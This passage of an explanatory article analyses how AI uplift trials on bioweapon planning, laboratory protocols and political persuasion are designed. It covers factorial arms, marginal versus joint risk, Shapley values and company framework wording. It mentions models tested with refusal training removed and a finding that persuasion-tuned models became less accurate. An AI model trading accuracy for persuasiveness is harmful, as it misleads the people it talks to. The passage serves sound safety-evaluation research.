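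Three of the five people with o1 and one of the five without it finished on their first attempt. After those who failed tried again, four people with o1 and three without had finished. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still lead by at least one person half of the time. A final laboratory test confirmed that three people with o1 and two without had made the right product.

The trial's treatment also included more than o1. An expert offered help to participants who were stuck, which could include writing another prompt with them. Some of the o1 group's success may have come from the expert's skill with chatbots. The help probably raised the control group's score as well, and the researchers say the procedure was too easy without AI to reveal much uplift.

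Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and concentrate on describing how people use AI. In their preliminary sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the chatbot told people to press red buttons on equipment that had none, a problem that a success rate would not have revealed. But a developer whose safeguards depend on a threshold, such as 15 points, still needs an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty.

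Anthropic has used the same two-arm design. It argues that AI should be compared with the most accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another had the same resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute lists no human uplift trials for six other developers as of July 2025, although Hong and colleagues cite one that OpenAI published in 2024.

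The gain in these trials is easier to attribute to Claude than it would be in a trial with three companies' models, but the trials cannot show how much Claude adds for someone who already uses another company's model.

### Adding an arm for an earlier model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with more arms. Biologists with PhDs had 16 working hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

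| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Higher than with Mythos Preview (difference significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, with more tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |

The arm with Opus 4.6 lets a reader divide the new model's gain into the gain from having the older model and the gain from the upgrade. In the invented study, if O were M's predecessor, 24 of the 30 points that M adds to search would already have been available from O (44 − 20), and the other 6 would come from replacing O with M (50 − 44). A two-arm trial would measure only the 30-point total, so a reader could mistake an ordinary update for a large jump in risk.

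In Anthropic's trial, protocols from the Mythos Preview group had an average of 2.3 fewer failures than those from the Opus 4.6 group. This difference could be due to chance, depending on how much the protocols varied within each group. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.5 to 4.1 with a standard deviation of 2 failures, and from −0.4 to 5.0 with a standard deviation of 3. The system card describes the improvement over the internet-only group as significant but gives only an average for the improvement over Opus 4.6.

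Safeguards may also have contributed to the difference. The card labels the Mythos Preview in this trial "h-only" (helpful-only), meaning it lacked the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. The card does not use that label for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had its ordinary safeguards, some of the 2.3 failures could come from its refusals instead of a difference in knowledge.

The estimated improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. Participants with Mythos Preview had only 1.3 fewer failures than those with Opus 4.5, because the Opus 4.5 group did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The extra day, different participants or chance could each explain why the group with the older model did better. The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control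 group of 11 people, so subtracting each trial's control result first would make the comparison fairer, but it would also add the sampling error of two more small groups.

The five agent runs both removed the person and added tools. They averaged 4.0 failures, close to the 4.3 for people with the same model. The biologists may have added little to what the model could do, or added a good deal that the extra tools made up for in their absence. An arm in which people had the same extra tools would help distinguish these explanations.

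A later system card, for Claude Mythos 5, describes a trial that had no arm without the model. Anthropic paired six biologists, three plant-disease specialists and three generalists, with people skilled at using language models, and asked each pair to plan a defense against a crop disease. Every pair had the model. Two of the generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic suggests in the card that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The trial can't test this, because it doesn't show how the specialist and generalist pairs would have compared without the model.

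That is a claim about an interaction, because it requires specialists to have a bigger advantage without the model than with it. The exercise tested both kinds of pair only with the model, which left the two cells without it empty. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise, but this is a guess about the missing cells and doesn't separate specialists from generalists. If the two kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is still notable, because many people would have expected the specialists to win easily.

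### A factorial with 77,000 participants

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three much larger experiments on political persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across the experiments, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied the model, its post-training (further training after the initial training on text), the instructions in its prompt, and whether it personalized its arguments.

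Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and prompting by up to 27 percent. The researchers conclude that both are likely to matter more than personalization or larger models. They also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that where the two methods made a model more persuasive, they systematically made it less accurate.

This design separates the effects of the prompt, further training and model size, which a two-arm trial would combine as "the AI". Separating them helps assign responsibility because different people control them. Any user can write a prompt, and anyone with a model's weights can train it further, but its size depends on the original developer. Researchers who tested only one model with one persuasive prompt would have credited the model with an effect that came partly from the prompt.

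The 51 and 27 percent are the largest gains the experiments found, so they probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. Using both methods would raise persuasiveness by 78 percent if the gains added and by 92 percent if they multiplied (1.51 × 1.27 = 1.92). Researchers would need cells with both methods on to find out which figure is closer, or whether the methods interfere with each other.

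Text experiments can fill so many cells because each cell takes little work to run. Software can give every participant a different model and prompt, a conversation takes minutes, and a survey can record the person's opinion right afterwards. With 77,000 people, 100 cells would have about 770 people each. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, each participant had 156 hours of laboratory sessions. One more arm of 76 people would need almost 12,000 hours of bench time, along with safety officers, materials, separate rooms and graders who don't know which arm a sample came from.

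Results from a large text experiment on biology questions may not apply to the laboratory. The two biology trials used similar models in mid-2025, but models more than tripled accuracy on computer tasks, while the estimated ratio for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, which might reflect no effect. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Text is the right medium for studying persuasion because the conversation itself changes someone's mind. In biology, a text experiment could show cheaply whether one company's model substitutes for another's on written questions, which would help researchers choose the arms for a laboratory trial.

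### A four-arm design with the internet always on

A laboratory trial can isolate one model with four cells instead of 100. Nearly everyone has internet access, so researchers can leave search on throughout and vary only whether participants have the model under test and whether they have other models. In the invented study, this two-by-two factorial design gives the following scores.

| Arm | Aids | Average score |
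|---|---|---|
| Neither | Search | 20 |
| Model under test | Search and M | 50 |
| Other models | Search and O | 44 |
| Both | Search, M and O | 54 |

A trial like Hong and colleagues' or Zhang and colleagues' would fill the top and bottom rows and report 34 points. One like Romero-Severson and colleagues' would fill the top two rows and report 30. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview roughly corresponds to the first three rows, with an older Claude model as O. Only the last row can show what M adds for someone who already has a good alternative.

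O can be a set of models from several companies, as long as researchers fix the list in advance and keep M off it. If M's developer has an older model that will stay available, it belongs on the list too. Zhang and colleagues gave people access to most of their models through a single tool. With a tool like this, researchers can hide M from half the participants by changing the settings.

Suppose the researchers recruit 160 novices, 40 per arm, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 20. If the estimates equal the true values, the trial supports these claims.

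| Claim | Calculation | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models together add to search | 54 − 20 | 34 | 25 to 43 |
| M adds for people without other models | 50 − 20 | 30 | 21 to 39 |
| M adds for people with other models | 54 − 44 | 10 | 1 to 19 |
| M adds on average over those two groups | (30 + 10) / 2 | 20 | 14 to 26 |
| M is better than the other models as a replacement | 50 − 44 | 6 | −3 to 15 |
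| Having other models changes M's effect | 10 − 30 | −20 | −32 to −8 |

The developer who promised safeguards at 15 points would learn that M clearly exceeds the limit for people without other models. For people who have them, the interval includes 15, so the trial would not show whether M exceeds the limit. Narrowing that interval to 5 points on either side would take about 123 people in each arm, or 492 in total. If the decision depends mainly on people who have other models, the researchers could instead put most of the participants in the bottom two arms and accept less precision elsewhere.

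A laboratory trial would be less precise because most of its outcomes are either success or failure. Dividing Hong and colleagues' 153 participants among four arms would leave about 38 in each. On a task with a success rate near 60 percent, the confidence interval for the difference between two arms would extend about 22 percentage points on either side, compared with 16 in their two-arm trial. On the main outcome, where about 6 percent succeeded, each arm would have about two successes.

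The average effect of M would be easier to detect, because it compares the 76 or 77 people who have M with everyone else. Its standard error would be about the same as in the two-arm comparison, but the effect would probably be smaller, since a two-arm trial compares all the models with none of them. In the invented study, M's average effect is 20 points and the bundle's is 34, so detecting M's effect equally well would take (34 / 20)² ≈ 2.9 times as many people. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would need about 440 participants, before allowing for low success rates.

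Scoring the steps within each task would recover some precision. Hong and colleagues followed participants through 22 steps in four of the tasks, and the arm with models had the higher completion rate in 21. These results are correlated, because the same people took part throughout and a person who fails one step usually misses those after it. But step scores still distinguish someone who nearly finished from someone who never began, and the four-arm trial could use them to compare all its arms.

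With enough participants, the four arms would still leave several questions open:

- How much M's effect depends on search, which is never off.
- Which of the other models matters. If O contains two companies' models, giving each its own switch would take eight arms.
- How much of M's effect comes from the model itself and how much from the tools in its product, such as a research mode. That would require an arm with those tools off.
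- How the 34 points should be divided. The Shapley value gives M 20 and O 14, but the equal split of their −20-point interaction is still a convention.
- How much M would add in the population, which depends on how many people already use other models.

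## Which estimate answers which question

The developer of M, who promised extra safeguards at 15 points, can now choose among several correct measurements of M, which answer different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can M do for someone with no other aid? | 30 − 10 | 20 |
| What does M add for someone who has only search? | 50 − 20 | 30 |
| What does releasing M add where people already have search and O? | 54 − 44 | 10 |
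| How much better is M than O for someone who has search and will use only one model? | 50 − 44 | 6 |
| What do M and O together add to search? | 54 − 20 | 34 |
| What does M add on average over the tested settings? | Main effect | 16.5 |
| How might the bundle's 44 points be shared out? | Shapley value | 16 |

Each of the first five answers is the difference between two cells, so it describes a change that could happen to a real group of people. The last two are averages of such changes. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a total. For example, if a government wanted the three suppliers to pay $44 million between them for monitoring, it could charge M's developer $16 million.

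But no single release or withdrawal of M changes the average score by 16 points, and adding shares doesn't predict the effect of a larger change either. M's share is 16 and O's is 11, a total of 27, but novices' average score falls from 54 to 20 when they lose both models, a loss of 34. The other 7 points are counted in search's share, which is 17 even though search adds only 10 points when both models are gone.

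### When either model is enough

Removing M from the full kit lowers novices' average score by 10 points and removing O lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 34. The separate drops account for only 14 of those 34 points because, with search available, either model alone provides most of the gain from having both. M's developer can truthfully report that M adds 10 points to what is already available, and O's developer can truthfully report 4. If each had promised to add safeguards once its model added 15 points, neither would have to, although the two models together raise the average score from 20 to 54.

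Measuring each model against search alone instead overstates their combined contribution. M adds 30 points and O adds 24, so the gains in the two reports total 54 points, 20 more than the models add when used together.

Epidemiologists have dealt with the same arithmetic for decades. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as having several possible mechanisms, each of which needs several component causes to act together. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened without a particular exposure. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) works through an invented group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Smoking and asbestos jointly caused 21 cases, and smoking without asbestos caused nine. Removing smoking would therefore prevent 30 of the 35 cases (86 percent), and removing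 asbestos would prevent 25 (71 percent, though the paper gives 61, apparently a slip). Both attributable fractions are correct, and they sum to 157 percent because removing either exposure would prevent the 21 joint cases.

Attributable fractions sum to 100 percent only when the components don't interact. The fractions for M and search, like those for smoking and asbestos, sum to more. Together M and search add 40 points to the bare condition, and novices lose 30 of those points without M and 20 without search, so the fractions are 75 and 50 percent. The fractions for M and O sum to less because M and O are substitutes. Of the 34 points they add together, novices lose 29 percent without M and 12 percent without O, for a total of only 41 percent.

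With enough redundancy, every single fraction can be zero. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Four of the five would have had to take precautions to prevent the disease. Williams and colleagues point out that some legal systems would hold every owner liable, because they drop the usual "but-for" test (would the harm have happened without this defendant?) when several parties contribute.

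Researchers can also report the interaction as an item of its own. VanderWeele and Knol (2018), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, cover methods for attributing effects to interactions, to which VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen contributed. For novices with search, this gives

34 = 30 (M without O) + 24 (O without M) − 20 (interaction).

The negative item is awkward in a chart of shares, but it shows that the models substitute for each other. The Shapley split of the same 34 points, 20 for M and 14 for O, does not show this.

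### The case for measuring the last addition

M's last-in contribution is what it adds when everything else is already present, here 10 points. The main argument for using it is that it predicts the effect of the decision the developer faces. If people can get nearly the same help from O, safeguards on M inconvenience its legitimate users and prevent little harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, thresholds should usually refer to the increase in risk.

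The estimate holds only if O stays available and people really use it. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse:

- People who want to do harm know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The invented study violates the third condition, because novices with both models score 54 and those with only one score 50 or 44. For people who don't know about O, M adds 30 points instead of 10. The developer also has to judge how well O's safeguards work, usually without access to the details. Some harms grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second equally bad chatbot can harm people who never used the first.

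Even with perfect information, two developers who both rely on last-in estimates can reach a result neither wants. Suppose safeguards completely prevent novices from using a model, and each developer thinks its safeguards are worthwhile only if they lower the average score by more than 12 points.

| | O without safeguards | O with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| M without safeguards | 54 | 50 |
| M with safeguards | 44 | 20 |

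When neither M nor O has safeguards, adding them to M alone lowers the score by 10, and adding them to O alone lowers it by 4. Neither reduction is worth the cost, so neither developer adds them. Safeguards on both would lower the score by 34 for a combined cost of 24. Once one developer has acted, the other's safeguards are worth adding, because they lower the score by a further 30 for M or 24 for O. It is therefore stable for both developers to add safeguards or for neither to, and they can move from neither to both only if at least one trusts the other to act or somebody makes them both do it.

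That is the best argument for joint estimates. A regulator can change both models' safeguards at once, so it needs the joint estimate, a 34-point reduction. M's developer could fairly reply that it doesn't control O and can't achieve that reduction alone. A promise to add safeguards if competitors do the same answers this objection, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains commitments of that kind.

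The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the last-in argument on moral grounds. It imagines a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether its conduct becomes acceptable when a second, equally careless laboratory opens. The post also estimates that, with three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total, which would still be far too high if the total is a serious risk of human extinction.

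One reader replied with an example in which the marginal risk is much smaller. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28 percent. With two developers it is 86.4 percent, so the third adds 2.88 points. If all three reported their last-in contributions, the figures would sum to 8.64 points out of 89.28.

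The post's author accepted the correction and noted that the original estimate is more accurate when risks are small. The example still supports the author's broader complaint, because three reports of 2.88 points would each sound reassuring but together describe a catastrophe. The 2.88 figure correctly predicts what would happen if one developer quit, but whether that excuses the developer is a moral question. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a related worry that if the AI systems competitors are expected to build are counted, every company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

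### Using shared credit to make decisions

People who give to charity have argued about a similar problem. In the post *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, Sempere (2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent, which is the last-in contribution. Sempere argues that this measure gives bad results when several people contribute and recommends the Shapley value instead, while admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

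Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A project produces 15 units of good if both give to it and nothing if only one does, and each donor could produce 10 units alone elsewhere. Each donor reasons that the project would fail without their money, so giving to it has a counterfactual impact of 15. Both therefore give to the project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. They have also counted the same 15 units twice. EA Forum's *Shapley values* says Shapley values can help people avoid this error. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units, which is less than 10, so both would correctly give elsewhere.

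Critics answered that the advice is wrong once the other donor has paid. The second donor can then produce either 15 units or 10, but following a simple Shapley calculation would still mean choosing the 10. Another objection involves donors who can substitute for each other. One charity needs $5,000 to save three lives, has no use for more, and is 99.9 percent certain to get the money from someone else. Another charity would save one life with money that nobody else will give. Splitting the credit between the first charity's two possible donors gives each 1.5 lives, so that charity looks better than the second, although a gift to the first would save only 0.003 additional lives on average.

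*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, but its author later agreed with a critic that it was the wrong tool and edited the post. A suggested compromise is to treat other people's settled choices as part of the environment and calculate Shapley values only for those who are still deciding. In the invented study, search stays available in every case, and M's figure depends on who is still deciding:

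- If O's owner has already committed to selling O, M's developer is the only player, and its Shapley value is the last-in contribution of 10.
- If both developers are still deciding, M gets 20 and O gets 14.
- If the two decide as one, their joint value is 34.

This compromise removes much, but not all, of the conflict between the two measures. In the example with the 12-point cost, the shares of 20 and 14 would lead both developers to add safeguards, which is the better outcome. But if O's developer refused, M's developer would bear that cost for a reduction of only 10. The original shares, with search as a third player, lead to a worse outcome. They are 16 for M and 11 for O, so only M's developer would act, again at a loss. Anyone who uses a Shapley value to make a decision therefore has to check that the other players will also act.

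### The wording of safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. Many use the term "marginal risk", meaning the difference in risk from some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. Its review found that company policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

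Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The table applies those six companies' wording to the invented study. The Anthropic entries come from its July 2026 policy, and the others come from the frameworks that Williams and colleagues quoted.

| Company and purpose | Operative words | Estimate for M |
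|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | 30, if those models add nothing to search |
| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis | "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | 10 |
| OpenAI, lowering safeguards after a competitor's release | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, lowering security | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | 6 |
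| Meta, critical threshold | "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether people still succeed without M |
| Microsoft, overall assessment | "including currently available open-weights models" | 10 if O's weights are public |
| Amazon, biological and cyber thresholds | "existing tools, such as internet search" | 30, or 10 if O counts as a tool |

Google DeepMind's wording compares two models side by side, which doesn't measure what one adds to the other. If novices with search scored 44 points using M alone or O alone, and 54 using both, the comparison would show no difference, but releasing M would still add 10 points. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes a risky model as "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

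Meta's wording is a but-for test, so it is the most affected when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose a threat requires a score of 40. Novices who have search score 50 with M and 44 with O, so the threat would still occur if only one of the models were removed. Neither model would meet Meta's threshold, even though novices with neither model score only 20.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use different baselines for different decisions. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical capabilities compares the model with the tools of 2021, which implies an estimate of 30, but its clause on competitors implies 10. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for one threshold and a current one for its marginal risk analysis. This is fine because whether a model is dangerous and whether one company's safeguards would help are separate questions, but a reader would be wrong to use the 10 to judge whether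 the model is dangerous.

Anthropic has taken some steps to prevent that mistake. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The May 2025 version of the policy that Williams and colleagues quote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, although Anthropic describes its previous policy as a promise to reduce risk regardless of what other developers did.

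Several of these texts are out of date or soon will be. Google has issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Meta has replaced its framework with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Outside guidance is no more uniform. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which nobody uses language models, so its marginal risk corresponds to the joint estimate of 34. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other available models could help judge a single release, but warns that total risk could grow rapidly if every release used that baseline. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose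 AI as allowing comparisons with open models for security measures, but find it unclear whether companies may also compare themselves with competitors when deciding on other safety measures.

### Publishing every cell

A company can't know which baseline a regulator will use in two years, but it can publish the average score in every cell so that readers can subtract whichever baseline they choose. Shapley values alone would not be enough, because studies with very different cell averages can have the same Shapley values.

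| Cell | Invented study | A study without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| S | 20 | 27 |
| M | 30 | 26 |
| O | 26 | 21 |
| MS | 50 | 43 |
| SO | 44 | 38 |
| MO | 32 | 37 |
| MSO | 54 | 54 |

Both studies give Shapley values of 16 for M, 17 for search and 11 for O, and in both the full bundle adds 44 points. But releasing M to people who already have search and O adds 10 points in the first study and 16 in the second, so only the second would trigger the developer's safeguards. Removing both models from the full kit subtracts 34 points in the first study and 27 in the second.

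Readers who have the results for every cell can also update M's average effect without a new trial. Suppose a survey finds that 10 percent of M's likely users have no other aid, 50 percent have search and 40 percent have search and O. M's average effect on them is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 21 points. This assumes that M, search and O have not changed since the trial and that the trial's novices resemble the surveyed users.

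Along with each cell's average, readers need the number of people and the standard deviation of their scores. If different people worked in the two cells being compared, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂), where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of people in each cell. If the same people worked in both cells, readers also need the correlation between their two scores. With the averages, readers can calculate interactions as differences or as ratios, the two scales that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, rather than rely on the scale the researchers chose.

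A full table for a dangerous task could show a would-be attacker which combination of products works best. In that case, the researchers could publish the numbers without naming O and give its name to regulators privately.
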